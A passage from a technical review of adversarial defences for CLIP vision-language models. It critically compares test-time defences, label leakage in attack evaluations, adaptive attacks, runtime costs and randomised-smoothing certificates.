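Clean accuracy fell only slightly on average, but it changed much more on some datasets. With five steps, it fell from 59.7% to 34.0% on ImageNet and rose from 42.6% to 53.2% on the satellite images of EuroSAT, the latter apparently because of the added noise. Raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.4 makes TTC counterattack more images, which increased accuracy at 1/255 from 39.2% to 44.5% but reduced clean accuracy from 59.8% to 47.8%.

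Su and Balogh (2025) point out in *ATAC* that the counterattack's objective only moves the vector away from its original position, without steering it towards the correct class.

### Tuning the prompt for each image

R-TPT (Robust Test-Time Prompt Tuning, 2025) tunes the text prompt anew for each image, whereas APT learns its prompts before deployment. It makes augmented views of the image (64 in Su and Balogh's tests) and picks those with confident predictions. It then takes a gradient step on the prompt to make the prediction for each of these views more confident. Finally, it combines the predictions, giving more weight to views whose vectors have close neighbours among the other views.

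Confidence here means low entropy. An older method, TPT, minimised the entropy of the average prediction p̄ over n views, which splits into two parts:

H(p̄) = (1/n) Σᵢ H(pᵢ) + (1/n) Σᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄)

The entropy of the average prediction is the sum of the views' average entropy and a measure of their disagreement. R-TPT minimises only the views' own entropy. Suppose that, in a choice between "dog" and "cat", one view gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 and another gives "cat" 0.9. The average prediction is even, with an entropy of 0.69, of which 0.33 is the views' own uncertainty and 0.37 is disagreement (the parts are rounded). If the attack still affects the second view, forcing the two to agree could make the first view's prediction worse.

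Prompt tuning seems to contribute very little to R-TPT's robustness. In *Beyond False Stability*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) measured the contribution of each part of R-TPT, using a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp-1B, eight datasets and 100-step PGD at 4/255. Averaging the augmented views gave 55.1% accuracy under attack, compared with 0.01% for the undefended model. Weighting the views raised this to 61.6%, and the full method, with prompt tuning, reached 61.9%. R-TPT is therefore mostly an ensemble of augmented views. Su and Balogh note that views with the wrong label can also form a tight cluster, which the weighting then favours.

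### Cleaning and correcting the embedding

Other defences change the image vector directly. CLIPure (2025) treats an attack as something that moves the vector to a place where the vectors of ordinary images are rare. It estimates the probability density p(u) of a vector u and moves towards higher density:

u ← u + η ∇ᵤ log p(u)

where η is the step size. The classifier then compares the cleaned vector with the class embeddings as usual. One version estimates the density with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic data, and the other uses a cosine similarity instead. Working on a few hundred numbers is much easier than cleaning 150,528 pixel values. Su and Balogh and Nie and colleagues both describe CLIPure but leave it out of their comparisons.

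ATAC (Augmentation-based Test-time Adversarial Correction), Su and Balogh's own method, uses augmentations to find out which way the attack moved the vector. Flipping or rotating an image disturbs an adversarial perturbation more than it disturbs the picture's content, so the views should lie nearer to the original position. Let u be the vector of the image and v₁ to v₅ those of five views: a mirror image and rotations by ±15 and ±30 degrees. ATAC computes the shifts, their average and how well they agree:

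dᵢ = vᵢ − u, d̄ = (1/5) Σᵢ dᵢ, c = (1/5) Σᵢ cos(dᵢ, d̄)

If c exceeds 0.85, ATAC replaces u with u + 7d̄ and normalises the result. Otherwise it leaves u alone. Five unrelated shifts of equal length would give c = 1/√5 = 0.45, and reaching 0.85 takes an average similarity of about 0.65 between them. Clean images give scattered shifts and attacked ones give aligned shifts, and c separates the two groups almost perfectly when the attacker ignores the defence. (The paper prints dᵢ with the opposite sign. That would push the vector away from the views and contradict its description of d̄ as a direction of recovery, so it is probably a misprint.)

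With a ViT-B/32 under ten-step PGD at 4/255, ATAC averaged 80.9% over 13 datasets. R-TPT averaged 33.1% and TTC 19.7%.

### Attackers who ignore the defence

All these figures come from attacking plain CLIP, saving the resulting images and then switching on the defence. Malik and colleagues call this realistic because attackers use publicly available models and do not know which defence a system applies. They add that the assumption is appropriate because their own method uses noise only to detect attacks. The first point has some merit, since someone who downloads CLIP to prepare images against an unknown service is in this position.

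The objection to this procedure is that it does not measure the worst case, which robust accuracy is supposed to estimate. Researchers publish these defences, often with code, so a widely used defence would not stay secret for long. An attacker can also try to evade a detector, just as they would try to fool a classifier. The procedure also makes comparisons with fine-tuned models misleading. In the tests in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, the attacker had the weights of the fine-tuned encoders and attacked the whole classifier, whereas the attacker facing TTC saw only part of the classifier. TeCoA's 26.5% and TTC's 39.2% at 1/255 were therefore measured against attackers with different access.

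An adaptive attack maximises the loss of the complete system:

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of E_r [ L( D_r(x + δ), y ) ]

Here D_r is the classifier with its defence, and r is the defence's random choices, such as noise or augmentations. The attacker averages the gradient over several draws of r. A threshold also hinders the attack, because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. For ATAC, Su and Balogh replaced the threshold with the smooth function σ(40(c − 0.85)), which rises from 0.12 at c = 0.80 to 0.88 at c = 0.90.

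The appendix of *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* derives an adaptive attack on TTC. It approximates the defender's whole counterattack by one gradient step from random noise δ⁰, so that the attacker maximises the loss on

x + δ⁰ + η ∇_δ ‖f(x + δ⁰) − f(x)‖

where the gradient is taken at δ⁰. The paper reports no results for this attack.

### More accurate under attack than without one

Some published results reveal the problem without any new experiment. The attacker is allowed to change nothing, so an image counts as robust only if the classifier also labels its unmodified version correctly. Worst-case robust accuracy can therefore never exceed clean accuracy. (For a defence with random choices, the same holds on average.) ATAC breaks this rule on all 13 datasets:

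| Dataset | Clean accuracy with ATAC (%) | Accuracy under PGD at 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.39 | 91.80 |
| OxfordPets | 85.15 | 87.46 |
| EuroSAT | 37.28 | 66.57 |
| FGVCAircraft | 19.65 | 50.02 |
| Country211 | 16.45 | 65.55 |
| Average of 13 | 60.20 | 80.94 |

The task in Country211 is to identify which of 211 countries a photograph was taken in. The classifier mislabelled at least 49% of the images when they were unchanged but labelled them correctly after the attack. Overall, it made more errors on unchanged photographs than on attacked ones.

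When Malik and colleagues removed TTC's threshold so that it counterattacked every image, accuracy was 70.9% on attacked images and 21.3% on clean ones.

The explanation is that PGD keeps raising the loss for the true label even when CLIP already misclassifies the image. Suppose the unmodified image has a similarity of 0.24 to the true class, "dog", and 0.25 to "cat", and PGD moves these to 0.14 and 0.33. If the augmentations undo half of this change, the views average 0.19 and 0.29, and each multiple of d̄ adds 0.05 to "dog" and takes 0.04 from "cat". Two multiples restore the original image's similarities and its wrong label. Seven give 0.49 and 0.05 before normalisation, and the classifier correctly classifies the image as "dog".

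In this case of label leakage, the attack started from the answer and moved directly away from it, so the defence could find the answer by going back along the same line and overshooting. Any multiple above 2.1 is enough in the example, which fits Su and Balogh's finding that the exact multiple hardly matters once it reaches about 3.

Su and Balogh recognised that their result is normally considered impossible, and tested whether leakage explained it by varying how much the attack depended on the true label. They used 4,000 images from each of six datasets. ATAC's average clean accuracy on these datasets is 58.1%.

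| Attack | Undefended CLIP (%) | ATAC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD at 4/255 | 0.0 | 81.4 |
| PGD at 127.5/255 | 0.0 | 88.7 |
| PGD at 4/255, stopped at the first wrong label | 0.0 | 54.1 |
| Label-free, 4/255 | 10.0 | 37.5 |
| Targeted at a wrong class, 4/255 | 0.2 | 35.4 |

Stopping the attack early leaves the defence less of a perturbation to reverse. Neither the label-free nor the targeted attack uses the true class, so reversing the perturbation does not necessarily lead towards that class. Accuracy fell by 27 to 46 points. Su and Balogh write that accuracy above the clean level disappears completely in these tests, but on the texture dataset DTD, ATAC scored 49.7% under the early-stopped attack and 38.5% on clean images. This attack may still take one step using the true label before it stops, which could be enough to reveal the class to the defence.

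ATAC's score of 98.25% in the second row of the table is the clearest evidence that the attack is at fault. A budget of 127.5/255 is half the full range, which lets the attacker turn every picture into the same uniform grey. No classifier can tell identical images apart, so true robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's ten equally common classes cannot be above about 10%.

Su and Balogh conclude that ATAC still matches or beats its competitors once the leak is gone. But they compare ATAC's results under the modified attacks with the competitors' results under ordinary PGD. R-TPT averaged 32.6% on the same six datasets under PGD, about three points below ATAC's 35.4% under the targeted attack. R-TPT's accuracy under the targeted attack is unknown.

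Switching to AutoAttack does not solve the problem if the attack is still run without accounting for the defence. Under a version of AutoAttack that combines six attacks at 4/255, ATAC averaged 60.2% accuracy on the six datasets, slightly above its 59.1% accuracy on clean images in the same test.

### Results against attackers who know the defence

Su and Balogh also designed two adaptive attacks against ATAC, "Lure" and "Avoid". For TTC, they used the attack proposed in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* as "Lure" and designed only "Avoid" themselves. "Lure" tries to trigger the defence and make its output wrong. "Avoid" tries to fool plain CLIP while keeping the defence switched off. Each attack ran for ten steps at 4/255. Every cell gives accuracy in percent under ordinary PGD, Lure and Avoid:

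| Dataset | TTC | ATAC |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 9.1 / 0.8 / 1.7 | 86.3 / 5.8 / 11.3 |
| Caltech256 | 27.3 / 4.6 / 8.8 | 90.9 / 15.8 / 47.5 |
| OxfordPets | 24.6 / 0.0 / 1.7 | 87.5 / 10.8 / 45.8 |
| StanfordCars | 12.8 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 70.8 / 4.2 / 18.3 |
| EuroSAT | 13.6 / 0.8 / 1.7 | 66.6 / 6.3 / 9.2 |
| DTD | 11.4 / 0.4 / 0.8 | 76.1 / 3.3 / 15.4 |
| Average | 16.5 / 1.1 / 2.4 | 79.7 / 7.7 / 24.6 |

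(The averages are recalculated from the rows, because the printed ones do not match them.)

ATAC loses nine-tenths of its apparent robustness under Lure, and TTC loses almost all of its own. The appendix lists a counterattack budget of 2/255 for TTC in these tests, half the budget in the main comparison, so TTC might do slightly better at its usual setting. Su and Balogh describe the robustness ATAC retains as nontrivial. They also count the attacker's extra computation in ATAC's favour, but this is 0.65 seconds per image, too little to deter an attacker.

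The remaining 7.7% is probably a loose upper bound. Avoid did worse than Lure because it keeps raising the loss on the true class, which aligns the shifts it is meant to scatter. Stopping at the first wrong label had already lowered ATAC's score by 27 points without any attempt to evade the threshold. Su and Balogh did not combine the two ideas.

### Comparing an image with a blurred copy

Nie and colleagues' defence, Contrastive Spectral Rectification (CSR, 2026), builds on their finding that attacks on CLIP depend on fine detail. It blurs the image with a filter that removes fine detail and compares the two vectors:

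C(x) = cos(f(x), f(x_low))

where x_low is the blurred copy. If C(x) is at least 0.85, CSR classifies the original image. Otherwise it takes three PGD steps to find a change δ of up to 4/255 that maximises

cos(f(x + δ), f(x_low)) − cos(f(x + δ), f(x))

The first term moves the vector towards a target, which TTC lacks. The second pushes it away from its current position, much as TTC does. CSR keeps the best candidate it finds along the way. It needs both terms to reach its full accuracy. On general object datasets, accuracy under attack was 51.6% with the first term alone, 44.7% with the second alone and 69.8% with both.

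Nie and colleagues compared CSR with TTC and FARE using a ViT-B/16 and 50-step attacks at 4/255. The clean accuracies match the paper's ImageNet results, so the test evidently used ImageNet, the dataset on which FARE had been tuned. "AutoAttack" here means only its APGD component. Accuracies are in percent:

| Attack | FARE | TTC | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0 | 40.9 | 62.5 |
| PGD, away from the true class text | 46.2 | 2.7 | 60.3 |
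| AutoAttack, away from the true class text | 45.9 | 0.3 | 60.1 |
| Targeted PGD | 46.7 | 25.4 | 46.9 |
| Targeted DLR | 46.3 | 6.8 | 46.4 |
| Targeted AutoAttack | 46.3 | 6.2 | 45.0 |
| Label-free PGD | 46.6 | 10.2 | 49.7 |
| Label-free AutoAttack | 46.0 | 1.6 | 47.6 |

TTC's collapse to 2.7% and 0.3% is informative because nothing suggests that these attacks took its counterattack into account. A longer attack was enough.

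CSR's 14-point lead over FARE is much less certain. It appears only under attacks that move images directly away from the true class, which leak the label most directly. Under targeted attacks, CSR and FARE are about equal. Leakage probably affects other results in the paper. On scene datasets, CSR's average accuracy was higher under 50-step PGD at 4/255 (43.8%) than on clean images (39.8%). Nie and colleagues suggest that attacked images carry information about the direction of the decision boundary.

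FARE's figures also look too high. Attacks at 4/255 lower its accuracy by at most 2.1 points here, whereas Schlarmann and colleagues' direct attack at the same budget lowered a larger FARE model's ImageNet accuracy from 70.4% to 33.3%. Most likely, Nie and colleagues computed the attacks on undefended CLIP and passed the same images to every model. TeCoA scored higher on attacked aircraft images (7.9%) than on clean ones (5.2%), which supports this explanation. If it is right, FARE's 46% measures how well it resists perturbations made for another encoder, and the table doesn't show whether CSR is more robust than FARE in the worst case.

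Nie and colleagues report no attack designed with knowledge of CSR. They argue that attacks confined to low frequencies need a much larger budget, but an attacker does not have to confine the attack in this way. The threshold of 0.85 corresponds to an angle of 32 degrees between the original and blurred vectors, while a change of only about 3 degrees may be enough to cross a class boundary. An attack that stops just past the boundary, or that penalises a low C(x), might therefore avoid detection.

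CSR was also tested against two attacks outside the usual pixel budget. It kept 57.3% accuracy when the attacker controlled a 32-by-32-pixel patch in a corner, since the filter removes much of the patch's effect. Accuracy fell to 3.7% when the attacker adjusted the colours of the whole image, because blurring does not remove colour changes and the blurred copy was therefore misclassified too.

### Counterattacks from several views

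Kim and Um (2026), in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, try to repair TTC in two ways. Their method, MAC (Multi-view guided Adaptive Counterattack), counterattacks an augmented view as well as the original image and averages the class scores of the two. It also replaces the all-or-nothing threshold with a weight on each counterattack. The weight depends on dᵢ, the relative distance that the vector of view i moves under a further random augmentation:

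wᵢ = σ((dᵢ − 0.7)/0.01)

Here σ is the logistic function used earlier. With these settings the weight still rises abruptly, from 0.12 at a distance of 0.68 to 0.88 at 0.72. The defender's perturbations may be as large as 8/255, and four steps are enough.

On ten datasets with a ViT-B/32 and 100-step PGD at 4/255, MAC averaged 45.2%, compared with 37.5% for R-TPT and 6.8% for TTC. Its clean accuracy was 58.7%, almost the same as undefended CLIP's 58.9%. Kim and Um then tested other attacks, with these average accuracies in percent:

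| Defence | C&W | AutoAttack | DI²-FGSM | Adaptive attack on MAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-TPT | 41.4 | 43.4 | 20.8 | 36.2 |
| TTC | 42.3 | 8.4 | 5.1 | 2.4 |
| MAC | 47.5 | 47.4 | 21.3 | 17.5 |

DI²-FGSM randomly transforms the image at every step, so its perturbations are more likely to survive augmentation. It is not tailored to MAC or R-TPT, yet it roughly halves the accuracy of both. The adaptive attack differentiates through the whole of MAC, using approximate gradients for the non-differentiable steps. R-TPT's 36.2% in the adaptive attack column is weak evidence of its robustness, because the attack was designed for MAC.

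Among these methods, MAC has the highest accuracy under the strongest reported adaptive attack, at 17.5%. This is not far below the 21.9% that FARE averaged on an encoder of the same size when Schlarmann and colleagues attacked it directly at 4/255, though the datasets and attacks differ. MAC's figure comes from a single attack run only by its own designers, and AutoAttack's results on published defences suggest that such figures usually fall under further testing.

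### False stability reverses under stronger noise

TTC treats unusually small movement as a sign of attack, while MAC looks for unusually large movement. Malik and colleagues show that both can be right. As they increased the strength of the added noise, attacked images went from moving less than clean ones to moving much more. The same reversal occurred with Gaussian noise and with changes of colour or geometry. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* had already observed that the movement of attacked images grows disproportionately with the noise, but did not use this for detection.

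Malik and colleagues think the reversal depends on how far the noise moves the vector. In their view, weak noise leaves it inside the small region where the attack placed it, while strong noise moves it back towards the region of clean images. Adding uniform noise of 48/255 to every image raised attacked accuracy on their eight datasets from 0.01% to 60.5%, whereas noise of 4/255 gave no useful protection.

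Their drift gate adds noise of 24/255 and runs another defence only if the image's vector moves by more than 0.85. The gate mainly protects clean images from unnecessary treatment. The accuracies are in percent:

| Defence | Clean | 100-step PGD at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| TTC with its own threshold | 61.7 | 69.7 |
| TTC with the drift gate | 73.2 | 69.6 |
| AOM | 53.9 | 73.7 |
| AOM with the drift gate | 72.9 | 72.4 |

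AOM averages the vectors of ten noisy copies of the image and moves the image's vector towards this average. At the setting in the table, it moves the vector 1.4 times the distance to the average, so it overshoots, as ATAC does. Without the gate, AOM too scored far higher on attacked images than on clean ones.

The gate removes that symptom by restoring clean accuracy, but the attacker still ignores the defence. Malik and colleagues also chose the noise strength and threshold using results on the same eight datasets, which may slightly overstate the method's performance. In further attacks, including one that averages gradients over random noise, the mean of clean and attacked accuracy fell by at most 2.6 points. These attacks followed the same protocol, so they do not test an attacker who keeps the movement under strong noise below 0.85.

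TTC's result also shows how much these figures depend on the model and settings. Malik and colleagues measured 69.7% for TTC, but Kim and Um measured 6.8% with the same number of steps and budget. The higher figure came from a larger encoder trained on different data, with weaker noise in TTC's threshold test.

### Running costs

A test-time defence repeats its work for every image, so its cost grows with use, whereas fine-tuning costs nothing once training is over. Three groups measured the time per image in milliseconds:

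| Method | Su and Balogh (RTX A6000) | Nie and colleagues (RTX 4090) | Kim and Um (A100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended CLIP | 3.6 | 3.4 | 60 |
| TTC | 20.7 | 35.2 | 80 |
| R-TPT | 916 | 176 | 6,730 |
| ATAC | 18.4 | – | – |
| CSR | – | 4.2 clean, 26.2 attacked | – |
| MAC | – | – | 140 |

The figures can be compared only within a column, because the encoders, hardware and batch sizes differ between columns. R-TPT takes 50 to 250 times as long as undefended CLIP because, for each image, it processes dozens of views and tunes a separate prompt. TAPT, another prompt-tuning method, needed 8.87 GB of memory per image in Kim and Um's tests, compared with 0.27 GB for MAC.

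Detection can avoid much of this computation when attacks are rare. CSR needs only one extra pass through the encoder for an image it classifies as clean. Malik and colleagues' gate also takes one extra pass, and 90.3% of clean images needed no further treatment.

### Combining both kinds of defence

If an attacker learned to evade a test-time defence, a robust encoder would still offer some protection. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* tested TTC on top of fine-tuned encoders at 1/255, with an attacker who knew the tuned weights but not the counterattack. Average accuracy rose from 26.5% to 29.1% with TeCoA, from 28.8% to 30.8% with PMG-AFT and from 20.0% to 33.9% with FARE. Fine-tuning makes an encoder less sensitive to pixel changes, which limits the effect of the defender's own perturbation. FARE's encoder kept more of its sensitivity in these tests, which would explain its larger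 gain.

Detecting attacks is harder on a robust encoder. TTC had to compute τ with the original CLIP, because the tuned encoders' embeddings barely changed when the noise was added. Malik and colleagues found that, with FARE or ΔCLIP, the embeddings of clean and attacked images moved too similarly to tell them apart, so their gate works with neither encoder. Without any test-time defence, FARE averaged 25.9% under attack on the eight datasets and ΔCLIP averaged 49.9%. Gated TTC on an ordinary encoder scored 69.6%, but its attacker did not know about the counterattack, whereas FARE and ΔCLIP had no defence that was kept from the attacker.

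## Guarantees from randomised smoothing

Attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A lower bound requires a proof, called a certificate, that no change to the image within a stated distance can alter the predicted label. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate for that distance. True robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and the accuracy measured under attack.

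Some methods prove robustness by tracing every allowed pixel change through a network's layers, but they take too much computation for large networks. Randomised smoothing needs only the network's predictions, so it works on encoders as large as CLIP's.

### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing turns a classifier f into a smoothed classifier g, which labels many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label:

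g(x) = argmax_c P( f(x + n) = c ), where n ~ N(0, σ²I)

Every pixel value receives its own Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Some test-time defences also average over noisy copies, but they have no proof. For the majority vote, Cohen and colleagues proved one in 2019. Let p_A be a lower bound on the share of noisy copies that get the top label, and p_B an upper bound on the share of the runner-up. Then g keeps its label for every change δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R, where

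R = (σ/2) [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

Here R is the certified radius, ‖δ‖₂ (the ℓ2 norm) is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Evaluators usually set p_B = 1 − p_A, which simplifies the formula to R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A). *Position* (2025), a paper on certification and security, describes this kind of worst-case derivation as the best-performing, ahead of those based on differential privacy.

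The proof works because the noisy copies of two nearby images overlap. An attacker who moves the image by δ also moves the centre of the noise, and this can lower the top label's share at most to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

R is the distance at which this worst case reaches one half.

For example, with σ = 0.25 and pixel values between 0 and 1, the procedure first labels 100 noisy copies to find the likely winner, say "dog". It then labels 10,000 fresh copies, of which 9,000 come out as "dog". The true share could be slightly below 90%, so the procedure uses a lower confidence bound, which is 0.890 at 99.9% confidence. The certified radius is 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(0.890) = 0.25 × 1.227 = 0.31. An attack of length 0.2 could reduce the share of "dog" to no less than 66%. If the lower bound had been below one half, the procedure would have abstained.

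The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 copies were labelled "dog", the lower bound would be 0.9993 and the radius 0.80. With 100,000 copies, the maximum radius would be 0.95. Larger radii need more noise, which makes the copies harder to classify.

The vote counts only labels, so neither the softmax temperature nor gradient masking can inflate the result. However, the guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier g, not to the original classifier, and it covers only the stability of the label, which may still be wrong.

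### A new prompt needs a new certificate

The votes depend on the class embeddings, so if a user changes the template or adds a class, the classifier is a new one and the old certificates no longer apply. *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* (Nirala, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with Open Vocabulary Certification (OVC), which treats the classifier with the new prompt as a slightly changed version of one already certified.

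Suppose the two classifiers disagree on at most a share ζ of the noisy copies of an image. The new classifier must then give the top label to at least p_A − ζ of them, so

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A − ζ)

Estimating a small ζ takes fewer copies than estimating p_A from scratch, 10,000 instead of 100,000 in this case.

It is hard to find a certified prompt that agrees closely enough with a new one. Nirala and colleagues split CLIP's 80 ImageNet templates into 70 known and 10 new ones, and found that even templates whose text embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.98 could give very different vote shares. Their method therefore ignores text similarity. For each image, it picks the known prompt whose stored predictions agree best with the new prompt's predictions on the same noisy copies. If the two still disagree on more than 1% of copies, it runs full certification. At σ = 0.25, about 70% of images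 needed full certification.

The speed-up was correspondingly small. For CLIP's ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it was 1.68 times at σ = 0.12 and 1.32 times at σ = 0.25, and at σ = 1 the method was slower than starting again. The method also reduces the radius, most of all for the most stable images. With σ = 0.25 and ζ = 0.01, the radius falls from 0.31 to 0.29 at a share of 0.890, and from 0.77 to 0.57 at a share of 0.999.

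Caching the image vectors, a simpler idea from the same paper, works much better. The image encoder doesn't take the prompt as input, so the vectors of the noisy copies stay the same when the text changes. Nirala and colleagues store all 100,000 vectors for each image and recompute only the dot products for a new prompt. This cut the time per image from 67 seconds to 1.44 seconds, a factor of 46, without reducing the certified radius. Most of the remaining time is spent reading the vectors from disk, since they take up 204.8 MB per image. The first certificate for each image still takes the full time, so caching helps when trying many prompts on a fixed collection but not when classifying a stream of new images.

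Replacing the stored vectors with a fitted Gaussian distribution reduces storage to 8.4 MB and raises the speed-up to 137 times. The estimated radii are no longer proven, because the true distribution may not be Gaussian, and some of them were too large. Lowering p_A by 1% removed these overestimates in the tests, but Nirala and colleagues have no bound on the error.

### Smoothing CLIP with and without a denoiser

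Noise with σ = 0.25 has a standard deviation of about 64 on the 0–255 pixel scale, and CLIP was not trained to handle images this noisy. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tested smoothing on a ViT-B/32 without further training. Across eight datasets, smoothing raised average accuracy under attack at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 from 4.0% to 24.7%, but lowered average clean accuracy from 70.3% to 51.5%.

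The 24.7% accuracy was measured under a 100-step PGD attack that averages gradients over 32 noisy copies, and is not certified. On ImageNet, Choi and colleagues report 16.8% measured and 9.8% certified accuracy for direct smoothing. The clean accuracies overstate how well smoothing does alone, because the original CLIP's prediction is used whenever the vote is too close. On ImageNet, clean accuracy was 45.2% with this fallback, but the certification procedure, which can abstain, labelled only 25.0% of images correctly.

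Choi and colleagues' own method uses one step of a diffusion model to remove the noise from each noisy copy before CLIP classifies it. The theorem still applies because it holds for any f, including a denoiser followed by a classifier. The denoiser is the part of DeepFloyd-IF, an openly available image generator, that enlarges small pictures. They chose it because it is trained to preserve the content of its input.

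They then adapt both networks to the task. DeepFloyd-IF generates one picture per class from the class name. The researchers fine-tune the denoiser on these pictures, and afterwards fine-tune CLIP to classify noisy versions that the denoiser has cleaned. The next table gives averages over the eight datasets, in percent. The clean accuracies belong to the versions tested at 0.5, and TeCoA was retrained here against ℓ2 attacks:

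| Method | Clean | Measured at 0.5 | Certified at 0.5 | Measured at 1.0 | Certified at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended CLIP | 70.3 | 4.0 | – | 1.5 | – |
| Smoothing alone | 51.5 | 24.7 | not reported | 7.4 | not reported |
| TeCoA | 65.7 | 36.8 | – | 16.1 | – |
| Denoiser with adaptation | 69.6 | 53.7 | 44.5 | 45.0 | 31.4 |

The certified 44.5% is a lower bound on the denoised classifier's robust accuracy, and it is higher than TeCoA's measured 36.8%, which is an upper bound. The denoised classifier is therefore more robust than this TeCoA model at that radius, apart from sampling error. Two measured figures could not establish this, because both would be upper bounds.

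Most of the gain comes from the denoiser. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at 0.5 was 9.8% with smoothing alone, 29.6% with the denoiser, 31.8% after adapting the denoiser, and 34.2% after adapting CLIP as well. Choi and colleagues call the method data-free because it needs no images from the task, although DeepFloyd-IF was trained on a very large image collection.

Certificates were much weaker on specialised images. On EuroSAT satellite images, the full method had 29.0% measured but only 11.0% certified accuracy at 0.5. On photographs of skin lesions, the figures were 17.6% and 5.8%.

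### ℓ2 radii and per-pixel budgets

A radius of 0.5 may look far larger than a budget of 4/255, or 0.016, but the two numbers limit different things. The ℓ2 norm limits the total change, while the per-pixel budget limits each value separately. If an attacker changes all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 image by ε, the ℓ2 length of the change is

‖δ‖₂ = ε √150,528 = 388 ε

A per-pixel attack can reach an L2 length of 1.52 with a budget of 1/255 and 6.09 with 4/255. A perturbation of length 0.5 spread evenly over the image changes each value by only about a third of a level. A certificate at 0.5 therefore does not cover even the mildest per-pixel attack in common use.

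A per-pixel guarantee also does not cover the ℓ2 attack. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 could change a single value by 127 levels, when a per-pixel budget of 4/255 allows only four, or change about 1,000 values by four levels each. Neither set of attacks contains the other, so robust accuracies under the two norms cannot be ranked against each other.

Certifying a budget of 4/255 through the ℓ2 norm would take a radius of 6.09. If the winning class received 99.9% of the votes, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 2, which is twice the full range of pixel values and would leave little of the image. Changing the type of noise does not help much. Nirala and colleagues note that for norms other than ℓ2, the available radii shrink with the square root of the number of pixel values and become too small to be useful.

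The meaning of a radius also depends on the image size and the scale of the pixel values. Choi and colleagues tested STL-10 at 96 by 96 pixels, where a change of length 0.5, spread evenly, alters each value by 0.77 levels. The radii in the OVC paper apply after CLIP's preprocessing, which divides pixel values by about 0.27, so a radius of 0.5 corresponds to about 0.13 on the usual scale. The CIFAR-10 images were also enlarged sevenfold, so the radius in the original image is about seven times smaller still. When Nirala and colleagues certified CLIP on the original pixel scale, they found very little robustness.

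### Certifying the embedding instead of the label

A certificate for the image vector itself would hold for every prompt. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, derive one by averaging the normalised vectors of the noisy copies instead of their labels. Let f̂(x) be this average, and let S be a score between 0 and 1 for how little the noise moves the vector:

S = ½ (1 + average of cos( f(x + n), f(x) ))

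For every attacked image x′ within an ℓ2 distance ε of x, they prove that

cos( f̂(x′), f(x) ) ≥ 2Φ( Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ ) − 1

provided that Φ⁻¹(S) > ε/σ. The texts come in only afterwards. If D is the distance from the clean vector to the nearest class boundary, as calculated earlier from the margin and the spacing of the class embeddings, the label is safe as long as this cosine stays above γ = √(1 − D²). The certified radius is then

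R = σ [ Φ⁻¹(S) − Φ⁻¹((1 + γ)/2) ]

One number per image, S, takes the place of 100,000 stored vectors, and a new prompt changes only γ.

CLIP's small margins make this condition very hard to meet. In the earlier example with a margin of 0.03, the boundary was 0.047 away, so γ is 0.9989 and S must exceed 0.9994 for the radius to be positive. The noisy copies would need an average cosine of almost 0.999 with the clean image.

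Xia and colleagues report much better results on ImageNet, but their classifier was not zero-shot. They used 50 classes, trained a classification layer on them, and added a small denoiser and a second network that corrects the vectors. With a ViT-L/14 and σ = 0.5, certified accuracy was 72.6% at a radius of 0.5 and 50.0% at 1.0. Ordinary smoothing of the same system gave 73.3% and 53.0%, so certifying the vector lowered accuracy only slightly. Without the two added networks, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 37.0%.

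The zero-shot test was image-to-text retrieval on COCO, where the model must pick the right caption for a photograph. Without smoothing, CLIP's accuracy on clean images was 56.1%. With smoothing at σ = 0.25, its certified accuracy was 19.6% at a radius of 0.125 and 9.3% at 0.5. SigLIP 2 had 67.7% accuracy without smoothing and 16.0% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. Xia and colleagues attribute the low figures to similar captions, which leave small margins.

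Even these figures look high. In the same paper's test on ImageNet images, with the same noise and radius, 0.0% of CLIP's vectors had a guaranteed cosine above 0.5. Retrieval would normally need a far higher cosine, such as the 0.96 or more implied by the famous paintings described earlier. The use of different photographs seems unlikely to explain the discrepancy.

### Guarantees against other changes

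Some recent certificates for image-text models cover changes other than pixel attacks. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) certifies changes described in words. Two prompts, such as "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza", define a plane in the embedding space. The method rotates the part of the image vector that lies in this plane towards the second prompt and leaves the rest unchanged. Because the class boundaries are flat, the method can calculate exactly where the label changes. In one case, the label stayed "gyoza" until 77% of the way through the chosen range, then became "samosa".

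This method needs no noisy copies, but it covers only one path through the embedding space. A pixel attack can immediately move an image's embedding off that path, and the embedding of a real photograph of a triangular gyoza may not lie on it.

*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) uses a smoothed encoder to defend against another threat, an attacker who tampers with some of the examples used to adapt a model.

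### The computing time for a certificate

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) puts the usual number of noisy copies at tens or hundreds of thousands per image. This is slow but feasible for CLIP alone. On an RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card, Nirala and colleagues needed 35 seconds to encode 100,000 copies with a ViT-B/32 and 146.5 seconds with a ViT-B/16.

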